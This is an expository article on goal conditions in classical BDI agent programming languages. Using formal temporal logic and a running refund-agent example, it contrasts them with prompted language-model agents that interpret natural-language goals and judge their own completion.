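# Goal conditions in agent programming and their loss in agents instructed in natural language

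## From goals a program can test to instructions a model must interpret

In computer science, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses and carries out actions over time, usually to pursue a goal that a person has set. The agent programming languages that researchers designed in the 1990s and 2000s stored this goal as a data structure. In some of these languages, the programmer could attach a *goal condition* to it, a statement that ordinary code can evaluate to tell whether the agent has reached the goal, violated it or lost any chance of reaching it. Agents built on large language models mostly receive their goal as English text. The model uses tools to act on the text, and it also judges when it has done what the text requires.

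A shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A clerk tells it to find out whether the carrier delivered order 4417, to refund the order, and not to write to the customer until finance has approved. The agent also runs a refund report each night. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) classifies the four kinds of goal in this example. It separates declarative goals, which describe a state of affairs (a "goal-to-be"), from procedural goals, which call for actions (a "goal-to-do"). Finding out about the delivery is a query goal, which the agent meets by learning the answer, whether yes or no. The refund is an achievement goal, because the shop must have refunded the order at some time. The ban on writing to the customer is a maintenance goal, because a condition must stay true over a period, here until finance approves. These three goals are declarative. The nightly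 report is a perform goal, which is procedural, and the agent meets it by running the report, even when there is nothing to put in it.

### The BDI agent

The most influential classical design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program organised around explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, gave engineering reasons for the same three parts, using air traffic control as their example.

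A program that sequences arriving aircraft receives wind readings from only some aircraft, at some places and times, so it needs a store of beliefs, the information it currently treats as true. It also needs a record of its objectives and their priorities, which may conflict. The wind can change while the program is calculating a landing order or after it has settled on one. Recalculating after every change would take up all the program's time, but without any recalculation it may follow a schedule that has become useless. Storing the chosen course of action separately, as an intention, lets the designer decide how often the program should reconsider it. Although these terms are psychological, they refer to ordinary software components. For Rao and Georgeff, a belief store may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

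Their interpreter runs in a loop. It reads a queue of events, generates options, adds some of them to its intentions, and executes an action if an intention calls for one at that moment. It then collects any new external events. Finally, it uses goal conditions to drop first the desires that have succeeded and the intentions it has satisfied, then the desires that have become impossible and the intentions it can no longer realise.

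The options come from a plan library, which the programmer writes in advance. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the situation in which the agent may use it, and a body of actions and subgoals. An adopted plan sits on a stack with the plans for its subgoals, like function calls in a program. For order 4417, the belief store might contain the facts that the customer paid and that finance has not yet approved. The goal of having refunded the order triggers a plan whose body calls the payment service. When the service reports back, the program stores the new fact. At the end of the cycle, a line of code looks for that fact, finds it and deletes the goal.

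OASIS, the system Rao and Georgeff describe, was in trials at Sydney airport at the time, with up to seventy or eighty agents running together on live radar data. Its sequencing agent keeps to a landing schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in the given order (success), or until it no longer believes that the next aircraft can make its assigned time (impossibility). If the wind shifts but every aircraft can still meet its time, neither condition is met and the agent keeps to the schedule.

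Such tests check the agent's belief store, not the world. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in their survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe beliefs as the agent's own view of its environment, which may be partial or inaccurate. If the payment service wrongly reports a refund, the condition comes out true even though the customer still has no money. The tests are also limited in what they can express. Rao and Georgeff concede that their ideal interpreter would need proofs that no program can compute in general, so their practical version stores only simple facts about the present, with no "either this or that" and no "if this, then that". A lookup in such a store is fast and has a definite result, largely because the programmer has already reduced the problem to facts of that kind.

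### The prompted agent

A prompted agent is a language model that receives its task in natural language and acts through tools. The model itself only generates text from text. An ordinary program around it, the *harness*, runs its tool calls, manages its input and determines when to call it again. Bolin (2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

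The harness first assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions and of the working directory, and the user's message. The model then returns either a request for a tool call or a message for the user. In the case of a tool call the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This goes on until the model produces a message without asking for another tool. With that the turn ends, and control returns to the user. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole passage from the user's input to the final message. Anthropic, in its own documentation, uses the word for a single round trip between model and tools.)

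Other agents follow much the same rule. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for building agents on Claude Code, the loop continues until Claude gives a response with no tool calls. GitHub's *Agent loop*, which covers the command-line version of Copilot, describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop." GitHub uses one signal for the end of the loop, which means only that the agent has stopped processing and is ready for another message, and a different signal for a completed task.

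That separation makes sense, because a message without a tool call may report a finished job, but it may also be a follow-up question, as Bolin notes. Anthropic mentions a third case, in which Claude reports that it could not proceed after the harness refused it a tool. The basic loop handles all three in the same way. Anthropic's harness does have stopping conditions that code evaluates, a maximum number of round trips and a maximum cost, but they measure effort, and neither is set by default. Developers can read a label on the final record to learn whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. Since no step in the loop compares the result with the request, "success" seems to mean little more than that the model stopped without an error and before reaching a limit.

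A model call is also limited by the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens (the small units that software cuts text into for a model) it may use, input and output together. Every tool result lengthens the prompt, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn. Harnesses therefore use *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary from which the agent can continue. In early versions of Codex, the user had to start compaction with a command, and the model wrote the summary. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically once it passes a set length. It gets back a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

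In the refund agent's context, the clerk's words about finance are one line among order records, carrier pages and replies from the payment service. After compaction, the model works from the text that replaced the original context. In a BDI agent with a goal store, the ban would be a separate entry, and new information about parcels would not displace it.

### Who interprets the instruction

Suppose the prompted agent looks up the parcel and calls the payment tool, which replies that the service has accepted the request. The agent then tells the clerk that it has refunded order 4417, and the turn ends. Whether this is true depends on whether the clerk counts an accepted request as a refund or requires the money to arrive first. It is also unclear whether the clerk wants a refund if the parcel has reached the customer, since the instruction joins the two requests without making one depend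 on the other.

The programmer of a BDI agent with a goal condition would have had to settle these points beforehand, because the code must specify which fact to test for. In a prompted agent, the model settles them while it works, possibly without leaving any trace, and then judges whether the outcome satisfies the instruction as it has understood it. This is the main difference between the two designs. It is also a large part of the newer design's appeal, since a clerk can write the instruction in ten seconds and no programmer has to foresee the case. But a misreading at the start can carry over into the final judgement, with no independent check to catch it.

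### Classical agents without a test

Many classical agents also had no such test. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) attributes the long-standing gap between agent logics and agent programming languages to this lack. The languages had concentrated on plans and goals-to-do and had no concept of a declarative goal. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues) makes the same complaint about systems in practical use. PRS, dMARS and JACK, three well-known BDI platforms, treated a goal as an event that triggers plans. Their builders had good reason to do this, because they meant the platforms for fast-changing environments and wanted to avoid long deliberation. But a program with no description of what a goal is meant to bring about cannot check whether it has achieved the goal, whether the goal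 has become impossible, or whether two goals interfere. These platforms therefore lacked the information to drop achieved and impossible goals, as Rao and Georgeff's theory required.

The survey *Planning in BDI agents* describes one class of BDI languages in which the agent carries out a predefined plan on the assumption that completing the plan achieves the goal. A refund agent of this kind would have a goal named "refund order", which is only a label that selects a plan. When the last step of the plan returns without an error, the goal counts as done, whatever the bank does afterwards.

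This comes close to the prompted agent, where the end of activity is also used in place of evidence of a result. But the classical programmer wrote the plan, so anyone can read it to see which steps "done" refers to. In the prompted agent, the model also composes the steps, so a reader has to reconstruct them from the record of each run.

Other classical languages did have the test. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan count GOAL, 2APL and the later versions of 3APL among the languages with declarative goals, and PRS, JACK, Jason, Jadex and the first version of 3APL among those that took the procedural view. The division is not strict, since even PRS and Jadex let the programmer give an achievement goal a *failure condition*, under which the agent drops the goal as unachievable or irrelevant. Programmers could also add declarative goals to a language that lacked them.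 Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge showed in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* how to define several types of declarative goal in AgentSpeak, the language on which Jason builds, using only patterns of ordinary plans.

### BDI ideas in the literature on language-model agents

Several writers have since tried to fit prompted agents into the older scheme. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, observe that traditional agents run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, while language-model agents derive their behaviour from pre-trained knowledge, prompts, memory and tools. They think the new systems keep the BDI concepts in a reinterpreted form. In their view, a model that picks its tools from natural-language descriptions adapts better to novel situations than an agent with a formal interface, but is harder to predict and verify.

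One of their examples, NatBDI, keeps the BDI cycle but stores beliefs as sentences, and developers write the plans in a controlled form of natural language. The system decides whether a plan applies by using a model to test whether one sentence follows from another. Plans therefore have conditions again, but the system checks them with a model instead of a lookup.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, maps beliefs to the agent's memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. He argues that goals should become "unambiguous, measurable objectives", and that a generative model may draft a plan but the architecture around it should adopt, monitor and revise that plan under explicit rules. He illustrates the design with an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of vehicles, but he reports no measured comparison, so evidence is still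 needed on how much the extra structure helps.

Agiollo and Omicini are more worried. Like Ricci and colleagues, they accuse builders of agents on top of machine-learning models of "eliminativism", because these builders increasingly treat notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary. They argue that this may do no harm in a simple system with few agents but weakens the engineering of larger ones. They also point out that the text in which a language-model agent keeps its picture of the world maps easily onto a belief store. That is fair for beliefs, but goals are harder, because a program cannot test a sentence stored as a "desire" until somebody has decided what would make it true.

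## The four goal types and the condition that belongs to each

The four kinds of goal in the refund example form a small tree. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues first separate the perform goal, which is action-based, from the other three, which are state-based. They then divide those three by whether a goal refers to one state or many. Achievement and query goals refer to a single state. At some moment the shop must have refunded order 4417, and at some moment the agent must know whether the parcel arrived. A maintenance goal, such as the ban on writing to the customer, refers to many states. This difference largely determines whether code can ever count a goal as met.

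The tree rests on a single definition of a goal, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe as a "mental attitude" that represents "preferred progressions" of a system, and that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". A progression is a series of states and the steps between them, so the definition covers goals about actions as well as results. The system may include the environment and other agents, because one agent can have the goal that another come to believe something.

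The clause about effort separates a goal from a specification. Engineers who verify software also describe the runs they want and check the program against that description, but the program need not contain it. If a refund program consists only of fixed plans, the goal exists only in the designer's documents. An agent with explicit goals keeps the description while it runs and uses it to choose what to do.

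### The goals as formulas

A goal picks out a set of preferred courses of events, so a logical formula can state it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Such a sequence, called a trace, gives the state of the whole system at each step, and in LTL it is infinite. The formula ◇φ ("eventually φ") means that φ holds now or at some later state, and □φ ("always φ") means that φ holds now and at every later state. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Bφ is true when the agent believes φ, and done(a) is true when the agent has just carried out the action a.

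| Goal | Formula | Read aloud | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | ◇φ | eventually φ | ◇refunded |
| Query | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | eventually the agent believes φ or believes not φ | ◇(B delivered ∨ B¬delivered) |
| Perform | ◇done(a) | eventually the agent has done a | ◇done(report) |
| Maintenance | □φ | always φ | □¬written |

In the achievement formula, φ may describe the environment or the agent's beliefs. ◇refunded is true if the shop refunds the order at some point, while ◇B refunded only requires the agent to believe at some point that the order has been refunded. The agent can test only the belief. That is enough for a query goal, because the goal is to form a belief. But the formula does not require the belief to be correct, so an agent that wrongly concludes that the parcel never arrived has satisfied it.

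Each goal type has its own condition that code can evaluate. An achievement goal has a success condition, which is φ itself, and sometimes a failure condition. For a query goal, the program checks whether its belief store contains φ or ¬φ. The condition of a perform goal is a record that a plan for the goal has run to the end without an exception. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues reject an earlier proposal that counted the goal as met as soon as the agent had selected a plan. A maintenance goal in its basic form has a condition for detecting when something is wrong, but none for ending the goal.

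Two entries in the last column do not yet match the example. □¬written forbids the agent from ever writing to the customer, and ◇done(report) is satisfied after one night.

### "Until", "whenever" and "achieve, then maintain"

The operator U, read "until", corrects the entry for the ban. φ U ψ is true if ψ holds now or at some later state, and φ holds at every state before that one. The clerk's instruction becomes ¬written U approved. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk give a similar example in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, where an assistant agent must not book travel until the budget is approved. This formula doesn't require the agent to book a trip, so they expect the programmer to add a separate goal for that. The clerk's ban likewise leaves open whether the customer should get a letter after approval.

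φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens, which the English word "until" doesn't make clear. If finance never replies, an agent that never writes to the customer has obeyed the clerk but still fails ¬written U approved. Logicians therefore also use a weaker "until", which is also true when φ holds forever. The two are easy to confuse. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) at one point treat "always φ" as equivalent to "φ until something impossible happens", but two pages later they correctly note that the second formula is false in LTL.

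"Eventually" can also be weaker than what a person means, because the condition has to hold at only one moment. If the bank reverses the payment the next day, ◇refunded is still true. Winikoff and colleagues met the same problem with an agent that books meetings, since people's diaries change after the booking. They proposed a combined type, "achieve then maintain", written ◇(φ₁ ∧ (φ₂ U τ)), where ∧ means "and". At some moment φ₁ holds, and from that moment φ₂ holds until τ. In their example, φ₁ means that the agent has scheduled the meeting, φ₂ that the participants are available, and τ that the meeting takes place. The shop could write ◇(refunded ∧ (¬reversed U windowClosed)), where windowClosed means that the period in which the bank can reverse the payment has ended.

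Dastani and colleagues extend this to five patterns. A property can hold throughout, up to some event, from some event onwards, between two events, or between two events every time the first occurs. The last pattern has the form □(τ → (φ U τ′)), "whenever τ, then φ until τ′". Their example is a rule that once the budget runs out, the agent books no travel until someone approves a new one. The clerk spoke only about order 4417, but a shop that wanted a new ban for each refund would need this form. The nightly report also needs a "whenever", written □(nightfall → ◇done(report)). Dastani and colleagues kept the list short because letting programmers use any LTL formula as a goal, as other researchers had done, requires extensive changes to an agent platform. These patterns reduce to the achievement and maintenance goals that several platforms already had.

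A reactive maintenance goal relaxes "always" by having the agent wait until the condition φ fails and then restore it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write this as □(¬φ → ◇φ), "whenever φ fails, φ eventually holds again". This suits a stock level or a battery, but not the clerk's ban, because nobody can unsend a letter. The formula also sets no limit on how long the repair may take.

### What a finite run can settle

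LTL formulas are true or false of infinite sequences, but anyone inspecting an agent has only a finite record of its run so far. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore gives a formula one of three values on a finite run. The formula is true if every continuation of the run would satisfy it, false if no continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. The idea comes from Kupferman and Vardi, who call a finite run that guarantees satisfaction a good prefix and one that rules it out a bad prefix.

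A finite run can confirm an achievement goal but cannot refute it. Once the shop has refunded the order, "eventually refunded" stays true whatever happens later. Until then, the refund could still come, however many months have passed. The same holds for query and perform goals, whose formulas also begin with "eventually". The reverse holds for an unbounded maintenance goal, which a finite run can refute but not confirm. A single letter makes □¬written permanently false, but after any number of days without a letter, the agent may still write one the next day.

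Reactive maintenance is harder to monitor than either. Any finite run can continue so that φ is always restored, or so that φ eventually becomes false and stays false, so no finite record can show whether the goal is met. Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable, for a given run, if a monitor might still report a violation or a satisfaction. By that definition, the reactive formula is not monitorable as it stands. A programmer who wants a verdict has to set a deadline for restoring φ.

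An "until" gives a maintenance goal an end. Bauer and colleagues give an example with the same form as the clerk's ban, in which nothing bad may happen before the program calls its initialisation function. Suppose the clerk gives the instruction on Monday, and by Thursday finance has not replied and the agent has not written. The verdict on ¬written U approved is inconclusive. A letter on Thursday would make the formula false, whatever finance decides later. If finance approves on Friday and no letter has gone out, the formula is permanently true, and the agent can delete the goal and write on Saturday. A monitor with only two values would have to report on Thursday that the agent had either kept the ban or broken it, which Bauer and colleagues argue is misleading. The weaker "until" gives the same verdict on each of these days, and differs only if somebody closes the case while finance still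 hasn't replied.

A deadline allows an achievement goal to be settled either way on a finite run, as "until" does for a maintenance goal. "Eventually refunded" cannot fail on a finite run, but "refunded within fourteen days" can. In plain LTL the shop could write ¬expired U refunded, meaning that the period does not expire before the refund. Once the period has expired without a refund, no continuation can satisfy the formula. Bauer and colleagues also construct monitors for a timed logic, TLTL, which expresses real-time requirements directly. Agent programs often put the deadline in the condition for dropping the goal. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, give a book-buying agent a goal that succeeds when its order's state is "done" and fails when the clock passes the order's deadline.

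Classical agents could also use a failure condition to give up an achievement goal that had no deadline. LTL alone never makes such a goal unreachable, because it admits every sequence of states as a continuation, including one in which the shop pays money into an account that the bank has closed. The failure condition adds the programmer's knowledge that such a payment is impossible. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the choice of this condition to the programmer. If it is wrong, the agent may abandon a refund it could have made.

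"Inconclusive" covers both a refund that the shop has not yet made and a ban that the agent has not yet broken, although a clerk reading a status report would want to tell them apart. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart divide inconclusive runs into those that will possibly conform to the property and those that will possibly violate it. This judgement is more informative, but the next event can still overturn it.

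### The four types in Jadex

Jadex, an agent platform from the University of Hamburg, had all four types before van Riemsdijk and colleagues published their definition. Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues (2005) compared it with five other systems and design methods in *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems*. All six had achievement goals or something equivalent, but only Jadex and JAM had both query and perform goals. The name a system gave a goal type did not always match the goal's behavior. In JACK, the keyword "maintain" produced what Braubach and colleagues call a preserve goal, which disappears as soon as its condition is violated.

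Their example is a simulated robot that cleans a building by day and guards it by night. For each piece of waste it notices, the robot gets an achievement goal with a target condition (the Jadex name for a success condition) that checks whether a known bin contains that piece. Finding a bin with space is a query goal, which succeeds at once if the robot already knows of one. The night patrol is a perform goal, set to start a new round after each completed one. Keeping the battery charged is a maintenance goal.

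A perform goal succeeds once at least one plan has run, and fails if no plan was applicable. An achievement or query goal can succeed or fail, but it can also end as "unknown" if some plans have run properly and the agent still cannot determine whether the target condition holds. For example, a refund agent that has sent the payment and received no reply would report "unknown" rather than success or failure. "Unknown" concerns the present state of the world, whereas an inconclusive verdict concerns events that have not happened yet. A maintenance goal has no final state. It is idle while its condition holds, and becomes "unmaintainable" if the agent knows of a violation and has no plan left to address it.

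Jadex also distinguishes a failure condition from a drop condition. For example, the refund has failed if the customer's account no longer exists, but if the clerk withdraws the request, the agent should drop the goal even though nothing has failed.

A Jadex programmer could, however, leave out the target condition. In the version that Braubach and Pokahr describe, an achievement goal without one succeeds when at least one of its plans finishes successfully. This may help explain why de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan counted Jadex among the languages with a procedural view of goals.

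### Goal patterns in KAOS

KAOS, a method of requirements engineering, uses similar types earlier, when engineers are still working out what a system should do. As van Lamsweerde describes them in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, an Achieve goal requires that a property hold at some future time, and a Cease goal requires that it stop holding. A Maintain goal requires that a property hold in every future state, and an Avoid goal requires that it hold in none, in both cases "unless some other property holds". Achieve and Cease goals make a system do something, while Maintain and Avoid goals restrict what it does. Ceasing φ means achieving ¬φ, and avoiding φ means maintaining ¬φ. An agent would therefore execute Cease goals like Achieve goals and Avoid goals like Maintain goals, and Braubach and colleagues saw no need for separate types in Jadex.

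The clerk's ban is an Avoid goal, "avoid writing to the customer unless finance has approved." This wording seems closer to what the clerk means than ¬written U approved, since "unless" does not require the approval ever to arrive. KAOS also records who is responsible for each goal, which would expose the problem. A goal assigned to a single component of the planned software is a requirement, while a goal assigned to a person or device outside the software is an assumption, which the software cannot enforce. Finance's approval is an assumption, and an engineer who had labelled it as one would hesitate to make the agent's success depend on it.

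van Lamsweerde also separates hard goals, which engineers can verify, from soft goals, whose satisfaction nobody can establish in a clear-cut way. He adds an Optimize pattern for behaviour that serves a soft goal better or worse. "Keep the customer happy" would be a soft goal. KAOS can record such a goal and use it to compare designs, but the Jadex researchers left soft goals out of their implementation.

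### Is the definition too narrow?

Braubach and Pokahr find the phrase "preferred progressions" in the 2008 definition too restrictive because, with an avoidance goal, doing nothing may be better than any action open to the agent. This objection does not seem strong, because a course of events in which the agent does nothing can be a preferred progression. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues themselves note that a maintenance goal may require the agent to refrain from certain actions.

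Their objection to the clause about effort is more serious. An agent may have a goal without any means of pursuing it, while it waits for an opportunity or for somebody else to achieve it. In their book-trading program, the buyer starts a new negotiation round every ten seconds and keeps its goal even when no seller offers the book at an acceptable price. Braubach and Pokahr call this a long-term goal. The seller has no plan for selling the book, only one for answering buyers who ask. They call its goal an interest goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues could accommodate the buyer, because they allow an agent to suspend a goal and resume it when that becomes possible and useful. The seller is harder to accommodate, unless refraining from counterproductive actions also counts as effort.

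Braubach and Pokahr would rather give up the strict definition and describe goals by typical properties, such as persisting over time, being possible, and being explicit in the program. Computer scientists had already settled on this kind of description for "agent". It would include the seller's goal but make the line between a goal and a specification less sharp. On either view, the goal condition remains. In the program, the seller's goal has the same two tests as the buyer's, one for a completed order and one for a missed deadline, and Jadex evaluates both even though the seller has no plan for reaching the goal.

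## How declarative-goal agents separate a finished plan from an achieved goal

Jadex can evaluate a goal's conditions even when the goal has no plan, whereas BDI languages that treat a goal as an event can use only the outcome of a plan. In JACK, according to Agent Oriented Software's *JACK Agent Manual* (2005), one part of the program posts an event and pauses until the event succeeds or fails. The agent then runs a plan for that type of event whose context condition, a test on the agent's beliefs, holds. Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007) explains that agents in this family of systems try one plan after another. The event succeeds when a plan runs to its end and fails if no applicable plan is left.

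Hübner and colleagues give an example in AgentSpeak, a robot with one plan for getting to a place:

`+!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(X,Y).`

The part before the colon is the trigger, the goal of being at position (X,Y). The middle part requires a battery charge above 20 percent, and the last part is the action, `go`. The plan fails if the robot's hardware reports that it did not execute `go`. If `go` returns normally, the plan counts as successful and the goal as achieved, even if somebody has pushed the robot aside in the meantime.

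### The construct Goal(s, P, f)

In 2002 Winikoff and colleagues proposed a statement for plan languages, Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". The success condition s and the failure condition f are formulas about the agent's beliefs, and they must never both be true in the same state. Each plan in P has a guard that must hold before the agent may use the plan. If one plan fails, the agent tries the others, so P ends when one succeeds or none is left to try.

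Execution from a given state S goes as follows:

1. If s or f already holds in S, the agent does nothing.
2. Otherwise it runs P, and aborts P at the first state in which s or f holds.
3. If P ends and neither condition holds, the agent returns to step 1, starting from the state in which P ended.

The goal succeeds if this process stops in a state where s holds, and fails if it stops in a state where f holds. The process stops if and only if s or f becomes true. Otherwise the sequence of states is infinite.

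Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat. Its goal is Goal(atfood, findfood, nofood), where atfood means that the cat and some food are in the same place, and nofood means that there is no food anywhere. The cat knows there is food on the table and plans to jump onto a chair and then onto the table. Once it is on the chair, a human moves the chair too far from the table for the cat to make the jump. The plan has failed, but neither atfood nor nofood is true, so the cat looks around again and plans to reach the table by way of a shelf. It happens to find food on the shelf, which makes atfood true, so it abandons the rest of the plan and eats there.

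Suppose the human had moved the food and left the chair alone. The cat would have completed its original plan and found an empty table. An event-based agent would count the goal as achieved. With Goal(s, P, f), the cat searches again if it believes there is food elsewhere, and fails if it believes there is none.

To show that a programming language could implement this, Winikoff and colleagues wrote the rules for a small plan language, CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), and built a prototype interpreter in Prolog. When the agent starts on a goal, the interpreter adds s and f to a set of watched conditions, which it checks before applying any other rule. If s follows from the beliefs, the interpreter raises an exception that ends the plan and turns the goal into `true`, and if f follows, the goal becomes `fail`. An exception for a higher goal also ends the goals below it. If P ends without triggering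 either condition, another rule restores the original P whether it succeeded or failed, so the plan's outcome doesn't determine the goal's.

For order 4417, let s be the condition "refunded", meaning that the money has reached the customer, and let f be the condition "unpayable", meaning that the customer has no account left to pay into. P contains one plan to refund the card and another to make a bank transfer.

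| Event | refunded | unpayable | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk gives the instruction | no | no | Starts the card plan |
| The card turns out to have expired, and the plan fails | no | no | Starts the transfer plan |
| The bank accepts the transfer order, and the plan ends without an error | no | no | Runs P again |
| The bank reports that the money has arrived | yes | no | Ends the goal as a success |

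An event-based agent would also get past the expired card by trying a second plan, but it would delete the goal when the bank accepted the order. The agent with Goal(s, P, f) rightly keeps the goal because the money has not arrived, but it also sends a second transfer. Repeating a plan can be harmless, as when a cat looks for food again, but repeating the payment plan may make the shop pay twice.

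The programmer can prevent this by having the plan wait for the bank's report before it ends. CAN cannot express this wait directly, because a test in a plan fails at once if the agent does not yet believe the condition. Sardina and Padgham list the same gap among the limitations of their own language. In *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues added a construct that delays the rest of a plan until a condition becomes true.

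### Five properties and three kinds of commitment

Winikoff and colleagues based their rules on five properties that a rational agent's goals should have, which they drew from a comparison of Rao and Georgeff's theory, another logic of goals, and the language GOAL. Goals should be persistent, so that the agent deletes one only when it succeeds or when there is a good reason to drop it. They should be unachieved, so that the agent drops a goal as soon as its condition is true, and does nothing if the condition was true from the start. They should be possible, so that the agent drops a goal as failed once f holds. They should also be consistent with each other, and known, meaning that the agent keeps a record of them.

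The three steps above guarantee the first three properties, and a list of current goals provides the last. Consistency takes more work because the agent has to compare the subgoals of a new goal with those of its existing goals, and some of these subgoals depend on which plan it will choose later. Limited resources complicate the comparison further. In one of Winikoff and colleagues' examples, 50 units of energy are available, a new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two subgoals that need 25 each. The agent has enough energy for the new goal and either subgoal (45 units), but not for the new goal and both subgoals (70). However, Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002), in *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents*, implemented the checking for a simple class of goals and found that it added no significant overhead.

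"A good reason to drop it" leaves room for different policies, which the BDI literature calls commitment strategies. Under blind commitment, the agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes the goal is impossible. An open-minded agent will in addition drop a goal when the reason for having it has gone, for example when the clerk withdraws the request for a refund. (The labels vary. Winikoff and colleagues call the middle policy "open minded".)

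In Goal(s, P, f), the programmer chooses among these strategies by writing f. A formula that is never true gives blind commitment, "unpayable" gives single-minded commitment, and "unpayable or no longer requested" gives open-minded commitment. A drawback of the last choice is that the agent reports failure when nobody wants the refund any more.

### The same behaviour from ordinary plans

The plan patterns of Hübner and colleagues start from a simple idea, a test at the end of each plan. With `?l(X,Y)` after `go(X,Y)`, the robot's plan fails unless the robot believes it is at (X,Y). They then add further plans for the other cases. Applied to a refund agent that has only the transfer plan, their pattern for open-minded commitment gives a program like this:

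```
+!refunded : refunded      <- true.
+!refunded : account_known <- transfer; ?refunded.
+!refunded : true          <- !refunded.
-!refunded : true          <- !refunded.
+refunded  : true          <- .dropGoal(refunded, true).
+unpayable : true          <- .dropGoal(refunded, false).
-requested : true          <- .dropGoal(refunded, true).
```

The first line covers an order that the shop has already refunded. The second is the programmer's own plan with the test added. The next two lines set the goal again when no other plan applies or a plan has failed. The last three lines react when the agent comes to believe that the refund has arrived, that it has become impossible, or that the clerk's request no longer stands. The action `.dropGoal` removes the goal and whatever plan the agent was running for it. With `true`, the larger plan that needed the refund continues with its next step, and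 with `false`, the larger plan fails.

Removing the last line leaves a program with single-minded commitment, and removing the last two leaves one with blind commitment. A preprocessor in Jason generates these lines from a short directive around the original plan.

Like Goal(s, P, f), the program can pay twice, because `?refunded` fails while the bank is still processing the transfer. Another pattern from Hübner and colleagues would help. In it, the agent records each plan it has tried and does not reuse it for the same goal. However, the agent may then run out of plans and drop the goal without achieving it.

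They treat a withdrawn goal as a success, which is the opposite of CAN's treatment. They use this deliberately when they rebuild Jadex's cleaning robot example in Jason. The robot has a goal called `patrol` for its night patrol, but the program never adds the belief `patrol`, so the robot keeps wandering until the night is over and the goal ends "successfully". This works well for a patrol, but a shop that counted withdrawn refunds as successes would have misleading figures, which is a good argument for Jadex's separate drop condition.

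### Goals without plans, and goals in the service of other goals

GOAL, the language of de Boer and colleagues, separates goals from plans further by having no counterpart to P. An agent's goals are formulas, and it cannot have a goal that its beliefs already imply. Two goals may contradict each other, because the agent can achieve them at different times. Winikoff and colleagues object that GOAL is too weak procedurally, since its plans cannot contain sequences of steps and can only react to the current situation. A refund that takes four calls in a fixed order would be awkward to write in GOAL.

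Sardina and Padgham found a different weakness in CAN. In their example, an agent who wants to quench her thirst adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has only bottled water left. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal of quenching her thirst because she cannot take the next step of her plan. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda because she has not bought any and some could still arrive. Both responses are wrong, and the CAN agent's error results from the same persistence that makes the cat so resourceful.

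Their language, CANPLAN2, restarts a goal only if restarting gives the agent something she can do. Otherwise the subgoal counts as blocked rather than failed, and the agent may switch to another plan for a higher goal. She then buys water. She looks for alternatives at the lowest level first, to preserve as much of her progress as possible. If she finds none at any level, she keeps the blocked plan and waits.

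Sardina and Padgham call this "flexible single-minded" commitment, and they prove that such an agent can drop a declarative goal only if it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, or if a higher goal no longer needs it. The last case arises when the higher goal has itself ended, when the agent has found another way to achieve the higher goal, or when the higher goal depends on advance planning that has found no solution. They also changed the agent's cycle so that after each plan step, the agent takes in all new events and then checks the conditions of all its active goals. In the earlier languages, an agent could keep pursuing a goal that had already come true.

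### The life cycle of a goal

An agent with several goals cannot work on all of them at once, so it needs a state for goals that it has neither finished nor given up. Braubach and colleagues describe three states for an adopted goal in Jadex: option, active and suspended. The agent works only on active goals. It can activate an option whenever it decides to, but it suspends a goal when the goal's context condition fails. For example, the context condition for a refund goal might be that the payment service is available. When the service comes back, the refund becomes an option again, and the agent may still decide to deal with something more urgent first. Braubach and colleagues compare the three states to the ready, running and blocked states of processes in an operating system.

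Thangarajah and colleagues work out the transitions in more detail using the example of a team of robots searching for survivors of an air crash. After half an hour, a robot called Alpha finds a survivor, suspends its search and adopts the achievement goal of getting the survivor to the base. Once the survivor is there, the goal's condition is true, so Alpha drops the goal and resumes its search. Later, Alpha is on its way to help another robot, Bravo, when it receives a message that Bravo's survivor is already at the base. Alpha aborts the goal of helping and goes back to searching.

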